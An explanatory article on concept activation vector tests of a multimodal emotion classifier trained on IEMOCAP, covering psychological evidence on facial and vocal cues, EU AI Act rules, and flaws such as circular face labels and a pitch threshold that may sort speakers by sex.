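# Concept-based explanations of emotion recognition in video, audio and text

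## Emotion classifiers and explanation by concepts

An emotion classifier is a computer model that assigns a clip, image or sentence one emotion label from a fixed list. Given a four-second clip of a person talking, it might return "angry". The kinds of input it takes, here video, audio and text, are called modalities, and a model that combines several is multimodal. Clinicians have used such systems to help diagnose schizophrenia and autism, according to *Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (Asokan, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

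An emotion classifier outputs a label without explaining it. Concept-based explanation tries to explain the label in terms of affective concepts, which are properties that bear on emotion and that a person can name and recognise, such as a high-pitched voice, a face far from its resting expression, or positive wording. A researcher collects examples of a concept, looks for a representation of it inside the trained network, and tests whether the score for an emotion depends on that representation. Asokan and colleagues found no earlier work that did this for emotion recognition across video, audio and text, and their study tried it on all three.

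### The demand for explanations

The usual argument for explaining emotion recognition models is that they can cause harm. Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023) write in *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* that machine learning often amplifies existing social biases, and that a biased emotion model could discriminate against the people it is used on or contribute to a wrong mental health diagnosis.

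*Recital 44* of the European Union's AI Act goes further, citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The obligations for high-risk systems listed there start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026.

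Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, except in some law enforcement uses. This provides only limited transparency. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the notice need not cover the system's purpose. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, provides a stronger right. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not prescribe a technique, and an organisation might well satisfy it without examining the network's internal workings.

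Under *Recital 18* of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, inferring an emotion from a smile or a raised voice counts as emotion recognition, but merely detecting the smile or raised voice does not. The Act's definition covers only inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a classifier that uses only typed text seems to fall outside it.

### IEMOCAP

Asokan and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on IEMOCAP, a database of about 12 hours of acted dialogue that the University of Southern California (USC) describes in *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*. Ten actors, five men and five women, performed in pairs. They memorised and rehearsed scripts for some dialogues and improvised others around a situation, such as news of a coming marriage. The recordings include video, speech, transcripts and motion capture of the face.

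The unit that receives a label is the utterance, one stretch of speech by one speaker. At least three people annotated each utterance, USC reports, choosing from anger, happiness, excitement, sadness, frustration, fear, surprise, neutral and "other". Annotators also rated the utterances on continuous dimensions. Two of these recur throughout research on emotion: valence, which is how pleasant an emotional state is, and arousal, which is how activated it is. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Sadness is unpleasant, like anger, but usually low in arousal. (USC's word for arousal is "activation", which has nothing to do with the activations of a neural network.)

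Asokan and colleagues kept six labels: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated. Happy and excited are both pleasant, and angry and frustrated are both unpleasant, but a model that labels a happy line "excited" scores no better than one that labels it "sad". The training set held 121 videos with 4,290 utterances, and the test set held 31 videos with 1,208 utterances. They call this a 70-30 split, but the utterance counts give about 78-22.

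The labels record the emotions that annotators perceived in actors' performances. What the actors felt is unknown, but this hardly matters because the network learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements. An explanation of the network therefore describes how it imitates people who watched actors, and it may not hold when the network is applied to patients or customers.

### The BC-LSTM network

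The classifier in the 2022 study is a bidirectional contextual LSTM (BC-LSTM), introduced by Poria, Cambria and colleagues in *Context-Dependent Sentiment Analysis in User-Generated Videos* (2017). Earlier systems treated each utterance separately, but BC-LSTM also uses the surrounding utterances in the same video. This context matters because a word like "fine" can mean something different after good news than after a quarrel. Poria and colleagues reported a 5-10% improvement over the best previous methods.

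Processing starts with three separate feature extractors, each of which turns one utterance into a list of numbers.

- For text, a method called word2vec represents every word of the transcript as 300 numbers, and a small convolutional network (a network that slides learned filters over its input) condenses the words into one list.
- For video, the filters of a second convolutional network span several frames as well as an area of the picture, so they can pick up movement.
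- For audio, a program called openSMILE measures acoustic properties such as pitch and intensity.

The classifier therefore receives pitch almost directly as an input. No extractor measures how positive the wording is or how far the face has moved from rest. If the classifier uses those properties, it has to learn them from word vectors and pixels during training. This difference matters when comparing a pitch concept with a face concept.

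The next stage uses bidirectional LSTMs to add context from the surrounding utterances. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information from each item to the next. A bidirectional LSTM processes the sequence forwards and backwards, so its output for an utterance depends on the utterances before and after it. BC-LSTM has one such network for each modality. It joins their three outputs end to end and passes them to a final recurrent network, which processes all the modalities together. A last ordinary layer leads to six scores, one per emotion, and the label is the emotion with the highest score. Layers that process a single modality are called unimodal, and layers after the joining are called fused. Asokan and colleagues trained the unimodal networks first and froze them while they trained the fused part.

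Context makes a network's response to an utterance harder to explain, because a recurrent layer adds information about neighbouring utterances to each utterance's representation. If the network's response to a quiet line resembles a response to high pitch, the high pitch may come from the shout just before it.

With six labels, BC-LSTM reached an accuracy of 41.7% on video alone, 47.4% on audio, 53.7% on text and 57.5% on all three together. Picking one of six labels at random would be right about 17% of the time. Text is the most accurate single input, and adding video and audio to it gains less than four points. The video branch is wrong on more than half of the clips, so any explanation of that branch describes a model that is usually wrong. The abstract of the same paper says that deep networks recognise emotion about as well as people do, but these figures do not support that.

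Asokan and colleagues chose BC-LSTM because it is simple and needs no information about the speaker, which makes its decisions easier to study. They acknowledge that models that track who is speaking had outperformed it by 2022. Later scores on IEMOCAP are comparable with theirs only where the model chooses among the same six labels, because choosing from a shorter list is easier.

### Activations, linear classifiers and gradients

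Three ideas are enough to follow how a concept test works, and a toy network shows all of them.

A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. Real layers produce hundreds of numbers, but suppose this one produces two. Two high-pitched utterances give the activations (4, 1) and (3, 0), and two low-pitched utterances give (1, 2) and (2, 3).

A linear classifier separates two groups by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Here the weights can be 1 and -1, which means subtracting the second number from the first. The high-pitched utterances both give 3 and the low-pitched ones both give -1, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The weights also define a direction from low pitch towards high pitch, along which the first number rises and the second falls by the same amount. In a real test this direction is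 the concept vector. The classifier finds a pitch direction only if one formed during the network's training, because nobody designed the layer to contain one.

This shows that the layer contains information about pitch, but not that the emotion label depends on it. The gradient can test that dependence, because it lists how fast an output changes as each number behind it changes. If the rest of the toy network computes the score for "angry" as twice the first number plus the second, the gradient is (2, 1). At (4, 1), the score is 9. A small step along the pitch direction, to (4.1, 0.9), makes the network's internal state slightly more like that of a high-pitched utterance, which raises the score to 9.1.

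Suppose the score for "sad" is the second number minus the first. The same step lowers that score by 0.2. A step along one concept vector can therefore raise the score for one target emotion (an emotion whose score a researcher wants to explain) and lower it for another. In the toy network, the step changes each score by the same amount for every utterance, because the scores are weighted sums. A real network applies nonlinear functions at every layer, so the gradient differs from one utterance to the next. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that Asokan and colleagues used, counts how often the change is positive over all the utterances of a class.

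### Heat maps and concepts

Most explanations of emotion models do not use concepts. Johnson and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on audio and visual models, 15 of which explained a model after training. Thirteen of those 15 scored the importance of individual input features, and only one, by Asokan and colleagues, used concepts. *Explainable AI for Audio and Visual Affective Computing* (Johnson, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2024), a larger review, covered 65 of 1,190 screened articles and still found only a limited set of methods in use.

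For images, the importance scores usually become a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels with the greatest effect on the result. Many methods can produce one. Grad-CAM builds the map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real one. LIME repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. All of these methods show where in the input the evidence lay.

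A heat map shows which part of a face influenced a classifier, but it may not show what the classifier detected there. The Facial Action Coding System, a standard scheme for describing faces, assigns a number to each visible movement of a facial muscle or muscle group and calls it an action unit. In action unit 12 the lip corners go up, as in a smile, and in action unit 15 they go down. Heat maps for a face labelled "happy" and a face labelled "sad" may both highlight the lip corners, and the maps alone do not distinguish the two movements. They also do not rule out that the classifier responded to a shadow or a moustache in the same place. A viewer who sees a smile in the highlighted area assumes that the classifier responded to the smile. Johnson and colleagues describe this as an interpretability gap, because the method shows which features matter but not why, and the user has to supply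 the reason. The gap is wider for sound, since few people can interpret a highlighted patch on a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a recording.

A concept test would examine the two movements separately. A researcher collects faces with and without action unit 12 (lip corners up), fits a vector that separates the two sets, and checks whether the score for "happy" rises along it. The researcher then repeats the test for action unit 15 (lip corners down). If the score rises for action unit 12 and falls for action unit 15, the classifier distinguishes the movements as a person would expect. If it rises for both, the classifier may be responding to any movement of the mouth, which a heat map would not show.

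The contrast is weaker for several of the systems that Johnson and colleagues reviewed. These systems take action units as input instead of pixels, so an ordinary importance score already refers to something with a name. Concept explanation is most useful when the input features have no names, as with raw video or word vectors.

Heat maps also have the advantage of explaining a single clip, while a TCAV score summarises a whole class of clips. Someone who wants to contest the label on her own job interview needs to know whether high pitch raised her score for "angry", not just that it tends to do so. A heat map also needs no list of concepts in advance, whereas a concept test covers only the properties that a researcher thought to include and could find examples of.

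## What studies of people offer as concepts

Most candidates for a concept test come from psychology. In production studies, psychologists measure faces or voices while people feel an emotion or act it. In perception studies, they present a recording to other people and ask which emotion it expresses. Research on the face has favoured perception studies, according to the review *From seeing to showing*. This imbalance is less of a problem for a classifier than for psychology, because the classifier also learns from what observers perceived.

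### Movements of the face

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) is the most detailed source of face concepts. A trained coder watches a video and marks which action units are present and how strong they are. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of studies on reactions to consumer products, lists nine action units for the upper face and 18 for the lower face, with further codes for the head and eyes. None of the codes refers to an emotion, so a coder can mark action unit 6, a raised cheek, without judging the emotion or assuming that raised cheeks go with happiness. This makes action units well suited to concept tests.

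The links between action units and emotions come from separate tables. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual proposals. Happiness goes with raised cheeks and raised lip corners (action units 6 and 12), known together as a Duchenne smile. Anger goes with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips (4, 5, 7 and 23). The combination for sadness includes raised inner brows, lowered brows and lowered lip corners (1, 4 and 15). A researcher could use a whole combination or a single movement as the concept. Lowered brows alone would not separate anger from sadness, because they belong to both combinations.

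Human coding is slow. Barrett and colleagues report that coders train for weeks and that experts reach an agreement of about .80 on individual action units. Software agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. On less controlled pictures in a 2017 competition, accuracy was below 83%, and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections, was below .65. F1 is more useful than accuracy here because most action units are absent from most pictures, so a program can have high accuracy while rarely reporting any. In recorded dialogue, parted lips (action unit 25) and a dropped jaw (26) may mostly indicate that someone is speaking, because talking produces both movements whatever the speaker feels.

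A coarser face concept, how far the face is from its resting state, draws on clinical work. Asokan and colleagues used a 2019 review by Grabowski and colleagues, *Emotional Expression in Psychiatric Conditions*, which places emotions on the scales of valence and arousal. They say these scales can distinguish neutral from extreme emotions, and they expect emotions high in arousal to move the face furthest from rest. Using this concept doesn't require coding individual muscles. But a broad smile and a scowl are both far from rest, so the concept might separate "excited" from "neutral" but not from "angry".

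### Pitch, loudness and speed of the voice

For the voice, Asokan and colleagues relied on Quinto, Thompson and Keating (2013), whose *Emotional Communication in Speech and Music* compares how speakers and musicians convey emotion. Speakers read a short scenario and then spoke emotionally neutral 14-syllable sentences, such as one about fetching milk for lunch, in each of six emotions. A recording engineer encouraged them to repeat each sentence until the emotion was clear. This gave 462 recordings, or 77 per emotion. Thirty-five students then guessed the emotions, and the researchers kept the 16 recordings per emotion that the students recognised best.

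The averages below are from those 96 recordings. The speech rates follow from dividing 14 syllables by the average duration.

| Emotion | Average pitch | Variation in pitch (standard deviation) | Speech rate | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritation | 214 Hz | 41 Hz | 5.8 syllables/s | 73.8 dB |
| Fear | 223 Hz | 28 Hz | 6.1 syllables/s | 74.8 dB |
| Happiness | 234 Hz | 59 Hz | 4.9 syllables/s | 74.0 dB |
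| Sadness | 174 Hz | 22 Hz | 4.5 syllables/s | 68.8 dB |
| Tenderness | 169 Hz | 33 Hz | 4.3 syllables/s | 68.8 dB |
| Neutral | 164 Hz | 28 Hz | 4.8 syllables/s | 71.7 dB |

Irritated, fearful and happy speech is higher in pitch and louder than sad or tender speech. This pattern follows arousal much more than valence. Irritated and happy speech differ by only 0.2 dB in intensity, so a loudness concept could hardly separate them. Pitch variation separates them better, and so does pitch direction, since pitch tended to fall over an irritated sentence and rise over a happy one.

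The averages support a pitch concept less strongly than they seem to. Quinto and colleagues kept only the recordings that listeners recognised best, so they probably selected voices that match a stereotype. They also had no category for excitement, and their speakers expressed irritation instead of full anger. Their statistical tests measured how evenly pitch and rhythm change from one syllable to the next. The steps in pitch were larger in happy speech than in sad speech (4.5 semitones against 2.4) but more even. They did not test pitch height, so those averages only describe the recordings. Earlier work that they cite gives better evidence on pitch height. Juslin and Laukka's meta-analysis of 104 speech studies and 41 music studies found that similar emotions bring similar acoustic changes in speech and music. Ilie and Thompson found that altering pitch height, intensity and tempo also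 had similar effects on listeners' ratings of speech and music.

A pitch concept also needs a correction for the speaker. In the table, happy and neutral speech differ by 70 Hz. Men's voices are typically lower than women's by more than that, so a fixed threshold in hertz would partly sort speakers by sex. Comparing each utterance with the speaker's usual pitch avoids this.

Researchers who want more than pitch can start from GeMAPS (the Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set), a short standard list of voice measurements that the openSMILE program can compute. In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) use a similar list and give each measurement a name listeners would understand. Their list includes loudness, pitch level, shrillness, breathiness, and small irregularities in frequency and amplitude. According to the literature they summarise, loudness, shrillness and both kinds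 of irregularity are high in happy, angry and fearful speech and low in sad, calm and neutral speech. These extra measurements therefore add detail about arousal but, again, little about valence.

Nasr and colleagues then measured these properties in the parts of each recording that most influenced a speech classifier, using CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips by 91 actors. When the classifier was right, the influential parts of angry clips averaged 2.03 sones in loudness and those of sad clips 0.19. When it was wrong, the averages were almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.43. The classifier seems to succeed on clips that sound the way the literature predicts. This is consistent with it relying on loudness, but the comparison does not test whether changing the loudness would change the label. The pitch figures are harder to trust. The average for correctly classified sad clips works out at roughly 30 Hz,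 far below a normal speaking voice, probably because it includes moments when the program detected no pitch.

All of these recordings are acted, and Quinto and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to natural speech. Scherer's 2003 review of vocal emotion research proposed separately studying how an emotion changes the speaker's voice, how the sound travels and what the listener concludes from it, as parts of one process. Recordings in which listeners easily recognise the acted emotion provide good evidence about how listeners judge emotion, but much less about how the voice changes when a person is actually angry.

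### Wording and appraisal

The simplest concept for text is polarity, a score from -1 to 1 for how negative or positive the wording is. A program can compute it from a dictionary in which "terrible" has a low score and "wonderful" a high one. Polarity roughly measures valence, which loudness and pitch height don't measure, so it can complement these voice concepts.

Polarity fails when the emotion is not in the words. The speakers in the 2013 study conveyed six emotions with the same sentences, so the sentence about milk gets the same score for every emotion. Irony is also a problem, because "wonderful" scores high even when someone says it after missing a train.

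Polarity also does not separate one unpleasant emotion from another. "You lost the tickets", "I lost the tickets" and "the tickets are lost" are about equally negative, but they suggest anger, guilt and sadness. Appraisal theory offers concepts for this difference. It holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event, for instance how pleasant it is, who is responsible for it and whether anything can be done about it. People tend to feel angry when they blame someone else for an unpleasant event, and sad when it is nobody's fault. Responsibility might therefore separate IEMOCAP's label "sad" from "angry" and "frustrated".

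Appraisals can also apply to video and audio. Appraisal theories predict that particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of a facial expression (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*). According to a recent extension of the theory, observers estimate the appraisals first and only then choose an emotion word. If this is right, "someone else is to blame" could be one concept with examples in video, audio and text. Researchers have since looked for appraisal vectors inside language models. Appraisals are harder to measure than polarity, however, because a word list cannot determine who is to blame. A person or another model has to interpret the event, and interpreters may disagree.

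### The dispute over facial expression

Barrett and colleagues dispute the assumption behind most face concepts that facial movements reveal what a person feels. They call inferring happiness from a smile a reverse inference. A production study measures how often happy people smile, but an observer needs to know how often smiling people are happy, and these rates can differ widely. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are angry, and that 30% of the angry people scowl but only 10% of the others do. Then 30 people scowl in anger and 90 scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or confusion. Only a quarter of the scowling people are angry, even though angry people are three times as likely to scowl.

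Before they will call a movement the expression of an emotion, Barrett and colleagues require four things:

- reliability, meaning that people make the movement often when they feel the emotion
- specificity, meaning that they rarely make it otherwise
- generalisability, meaning that both hold across studies, situations and populations
- validity, meaning that independent evidence confirms the person is in that emotional state

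For reliability and specificity, they count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

Spontaneous facial expressions are only weakly linked to emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The average correlation between the intensity of the predicted expression and the measured emotion was .31. People made the predicted expression in only 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions.

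Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often an expression occurs without its emotion. The Duchenne smile is one of the better-studied cases. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the first study did so while interacting socially. Contact with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

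When assessing generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies, but they did find perception studies. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers associate with fear.

Validity is the hardest requirement to meet because there is no objective test for an emotion. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Researchers mostly have to trust what participants report, or assume that a sad film made them sad. This weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. An inaccurate measure of emotion usually lowers its correlation with anything else, so the true correlation between felt emotion and facial expression could be higher than .31.

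In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) published further meta-analyses on the same six emotions. The average effect size for co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was .13 when they counted only complete expressions coded with FACS, and .23 when they added partial expressions and other coding systems. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression was .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

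*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply in the journal *Emotion* that defends consistent expression, interprets the same numbers as a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. The two sides disagree more about how strong the association must be than about the data. If feeling and expression were both yes-or-no measures that split people evenly, a correlation of .30 would mean that they matched for 65% of people, against 50% by chance. An association of that size is meaningful to a psychologist who compares groups, but far too weak for an employer or a doctor who wants to know what one person feels.

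Some defenders have also changed the theory. Keltner and Cordaro, in an online *Debate* with two critics, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for emotional signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives an evolutionary reason: people display an emotion only where showing it helped their ancestors more than it harmed them. Jealousy, envy and regret are among its examples of emotions that seem to lack a distinct facial expression. On this view, a weak link between face and feeling is not surprising, and a model that combines several modalities has an advantage over one that uses only faces.

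Evidence on culture gives the defenders more support. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study how facial expressions in real-world behaviour vary with social situations, according to their abstract, which Bownds (2020) reprints as *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. However, a regular link between an expression and a situation such as a wedding does not show what the guests feel. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review that includes 15 studies of spontaneous expression, found that expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were largely consistent across cultures, though their intensity and frequency varied. People from East Asian cultures tended to restrain their expressions more. Most of the comparisons were between Eastern and Western countries, so they do not fill the gap in evidence about remote societies.

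*More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent production study. In a laboratory, 163 Dutch speakers sat alone in front of a camera and described events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants then chose the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Software coded 25 action units in 3,541 clips, and the analysis corrected for how common each movement was overall, so that frequent smiling would not count as a sign of every emotion.

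Nine of the 22 emotions each had their own facial pattern, such as raised cheeks and closed eyes for sexual desire. Eight shared a pattern with one other emotion. Hope and inspiration, for example, both went with raised eyebrows. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial action. This is better evidence of specificity than most earlier studies provide, and it comes from unposed faces. But participants picked their own most expressive moments, which leaves out the times when they felt something and showed little. The patterns are also group averages, so a raised eyebrow does not prove that a person feels hope.

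### Signs of feeling and cues for a classifier

A classifier can use a movement that is a poor sign of what a person feels. In the example above, only 30 of the 120 scowling people were angry. Suppose annotators watch the recordings and label 96 of the 120 "angry" because they share the common belief that a scowl means anger. A network trained on their labels will make fewer errors if it responds to scowls. A concept test could then correctly find that the score for "angry" rises with lowered brows, even though most of the scowling people were not angry.

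Perception studies are therefore a better guide to such a network than production studies. They also indicate how much the labels depend on how researchers ask for them. Barrett and colleagues rate the reliability of the emotion labels that adults in industrialised countries give to faces as moderate to strong when the adults choose from a short list, but only weak to moderate when they answer in their own words. The IEMOCAP annotators chose from a list, so their agreement may be partly due to the list.

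Barrett and colleagues report that when students in several countries posed anger, fear and surprise, their faces matched the predicted expressions with moderate to strong reliability, well above the rates for spontaneous faces. Professional actors were less predictable. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors who had received detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. IEMOCAP's actors also worked from detailed situations, so its angry clips may not contain scowls.

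A movement may be an excellent sign of an emotion for people but play no part in a classifier's decision, because the network never learned to detect it or learned to rely on an easier cue in the words. Psychology can suggest which concepts to test, but only a test on the network can show which ones it uses. Finding that the network uses a concept does not show that the concept is a valid sign of the emotion. If the score for "angry" depends on lowered brows, a person who frowns when concentrating has good reason to contest the label.

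### Choosing a concept

A good concept is something a viewer can see or a listener can hear, such as raised lip corners or a raised voice. A positive result for "suppressed anger" would be hard to interpret because nobody can see it. Single movements also seem safer than complete expressions. The effect size of .13 for complete expressions suggests that few examples in natural recordings will show all of an expression's action units at once.

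The researcher must also be able to measure the concept without using the emotion label. If the examples of a "moving face" are all the clips labelled "excited", the vector may encode excitement, in which case the test would only show that the score for "excited" depends on excitement. Action units, pitch relative to the speaker's usual pitch, and polarity meet this requirement because a coder or program can determine them without knowing the label. Departure from a resting face meets it only if someone measures the departure.

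The data must contain enough examples of a concept, and the concept must vary within each emotion. In the meta-analyses by Durán and Fernández-Dols, the link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust, but a nose-wrinkle concept is of little use for a database with few disgusted faces. Loudness is common in recorded dialogue, but if all the angry clips are loud and no others are, no test can separate the concept from the label. The researcher needs some calm clips that are loud and some angry clips that are quiet.

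Finally, the people who read an explanation have to understand its concepts in the same way. Coders' agreement of about .80 on action units gives a benchmark, but those coders are experts with weeks of training, and a layperson may not know what a "lid tightener" is. Pitch can be measured precisely, but listeners may also describe a loud or shrill voice as high. Before using a concept, a researcher can ask several people who have not seen the emotion labels to sort a sample of clips by it. If they cannot agree on which clips show the concept, naming it will not explain the classifier's decision to other people.

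## Building example sets for face, pitch and word polarity

A concept vector depends on its example set, which contains positive examples that show the concept and negative examples that do not. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes it as a relative vector that points from the negative examples towards the positive ones. A vector for "high pitch" can therefore encode anything that the positive utterances share and the negative ones lack.

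Asokan and colleagues built one example set per modality from IEMOCAP. They call the concepts "variations in physiognomy" (departure from a resting face), "voice pitch", and "utterance polarity" (the sentiment of the words).

| Concept | Positive examples | Negative examples | Emotions listed for positives | Emotions listed for negatives | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations in physiognomy | 2,200 | 2,200 | happy, excited, frustrated | neutral | Emotion label, plus manual inspection of a few videos |
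| Voice pitch | 620 | 1,706 | happy, excited, frustrated | neutral | Estimated pitch above 250 Hz |
| Utterance polarity | 1,361 | 792 | happy, neutral, excited | sad, angry, frustrated | Score from the program TextBlob |

Asokan and colleagues took the examples from the videos with the most utterances of the listed emotions. They do not explain how they got 4,400 face examples when the whole training set has only 4,290 utterances and the listed emotions exclude sad and angry ones. They may have added test utterances, used some utterances twice, or counted the empty steps that pad short videos to a common length.

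In the pitch set, 73% of utterances are low-pitched, so a classifier could reach 73% accuracy by ignoring the activations and calling every utterance low-pitched. Asokan and colleagues report no correction for this imbalance. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of automated scoring for language learners, corrects for unequal sets by giving more weight to errors on the rarer class.

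### A face concept made from emotion labels

Asokan and colleagues motivate the face concept by saying that anger and excitement bring extreme changes in facial expression. But after looking through a small subset of the videos, they chose happy, excited and frustrated utterances as positive examples, and no angry ones. Perhaps the angry actors in those videos kept their faces fairly still, but this is a guess.

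They did not measure how far any face had moved, so an utterance labelled "happy" could become a positive example even if the actor's face was motionless, and a neutral one could become a negative example even if the actor grimaced. They acknowledge that the set is only an approximation and suggest this may explain some of their inconsistent results.

The larger problem is that the labelling is circular. The emotion labels define the concept, and the concept is then supposed to explain how the network predicts those labels. A high score for happiness would tend to follow whatever the actors' faces did:

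1. Training teaches the video branch to give a high "happy" score to clips labelled "happy" and a low one to clips labelled "neutral". If the training works at all, the two kinds of clip produce different activations.
2. The concept classifier receives happy clips among its positive examples and neutral clips as its negative examples. The vector it finds points away from the neutral activations and towards the others.
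3. A small step along this vector makes an activation more like that of a happy clip, so the "happy" score tends to rise.
4. The TCAV score is the share of happy clips for which the "happy" score rises, so it tends to be high.

For example, suppose a layer in a toy network produces two numbers, the first high when the actor leans forward and the second high when the face moves. Two happy clips give (3, 0) and (3, 1), and two neutral clips give (0, 0) and (0, 1). The face moves in one clip of each pair, so only posture separates happy from neutral, and the concept vector is (1, 0). If the "happy" score is twice the first number, a step of 0.1 along the vector raises the score by 0.2 for both happy clips, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. A reader who takes the vector to represent facial movement would conclude that the network recognises happiness from a moving face, when it uses only posture.

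In the real network, a high score is likely but not certain, because the positive examples mix three emotions and a step towards frustration could lower the "happy" score. Even so, a high score for "happy" is weak evidence that the network uses facial movement. Asokan and colleagues found the highest face scores in the video branch for happy and excited. They took this as support for their assumption about arousal, but circular labelling would produce the same result.

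The problem is probably worse in the fused layers. Happy and neutral clips also differ in wording and tone of voice, and a fused layer contains information about both. Since text is the classifier's most accurate input, a "face" vector from a fused layer might mostly encode words.

The test is less circular for anger because neither set contains angry clips. Even so, a high score for "angry" would show only that the network distinguishes angry from neutral in a similar way to how it distinguishes the three pooled emotions from neutral.

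Emotion labels may be a reasonable stand-in for facial movement. If happy, excited and frustrated actors move their faces more than neutral ones, the vector will partly encode movement. That may well be true of IEMOCAP, but researchers would have to measure the faces to find out, and those measurements could then replace the labels.

### A pitch threshold that may sort speakers by sex

The pitch rule is better because it uses a measurement. Asokan and colleagues ran a pitch estimation program on every utterance and set a threshold of 250 Hz for positive examples. They don't make clear whether every utterance above the threshold counted, or only those that were also labeled with one of the three listed emotions. If the label was also required, the pitch set is partly circular too. Anger is again missing from the list, although they name it as an emotion with high pitch.

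The threshold is the same for men and women. *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships*, a study of couples' conversations, puts typical speech at 75–150 Hz for men and 150–300 Hz for women, although strong arousal can widen both ranges. In recorded readings for *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, women averaged 189 Hz (standard deviation 29 Hz) and men 123 Hz (standard deviation 28 Hz). A voice of 250 Hz is about 2 standard deviations above the women's average and 4.5 above the men's.

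Individual speakers show the same pattern. *Saar-Voice* (2026) covers four women and five men who speak the Saarbrücken dialect of German. Only one of the nine, a woman, had an average pitch above 250 Hz, but all four women and one of the men exceeded that in the highest 5% of their speech.

*The German hearing in noise test with a female talker* reports pitch measurements for two speakers. The woman's pitch averaged 179 Hz and ranged from 125 to 245 Hz, while the man's averaged 105 Hz and ranged from 80 to 143 Hz. If both got excited and raised their average pitch by six semitones (half an octave, or a factor of about 1.41), the woman would reach 253 Hz and the man 148 Hz. Both would be above their measured ranges, but only the woman's utterance would count as high-pitched. The man would have to rise by 15 semitones, more than an octave, to pass the threshold.

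The 620 positive examples therefore probably include far more women than men, and the vector may point partly from male voices to female ones. If the score for "angry" rises along the vector, the network may be responding to raised voices, or it may be more inclined to label women angry. In the second case, the test result would make a bias look like a sensible use of pitch.

The threshold probably does not separate men from women completely. *Acoustic analysis of clients’ expression of self-compassion, self-criticism, and self-protection* reviews earlier work in which angry speech ranges from roughly 140 to 400 Hz, so some men's shouts should exceed 250 Hz. The counts also suggest that the threshold was slightly less strict than it looks. If women spoke half of the 2,326 examples and no man passed, 53% of the women's utterances must have exceeded 250 Hz, which seems high for average pitch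 given that many of the utterances were neutral. Either some men passed, or the pitch assigned to an utterance was closer to its peak than to its average. Asokan and colleagues do not report the number of men and women in each set, which would show how serious the problem is.

The remedy is to compare each utterance with the speaker's own usual pitch. If *f* is the pitch of the utterance and *m* is the speaker's usual pitch, the rise in semitones is 12 × log₂(*f*/*m*). Both speakers in the example score 6, so any threshold on this scale treats them alike. Another method, used for speech synthesis in *Improved Prosodic Clustering for Multispeaker and Speaker-independent Phoneme-level Prosody Control* (2021), subtracts the speaker's mean pitch and divides by the spread of that speaker's pitch. This also accounts for some people's voices varying more than others'.

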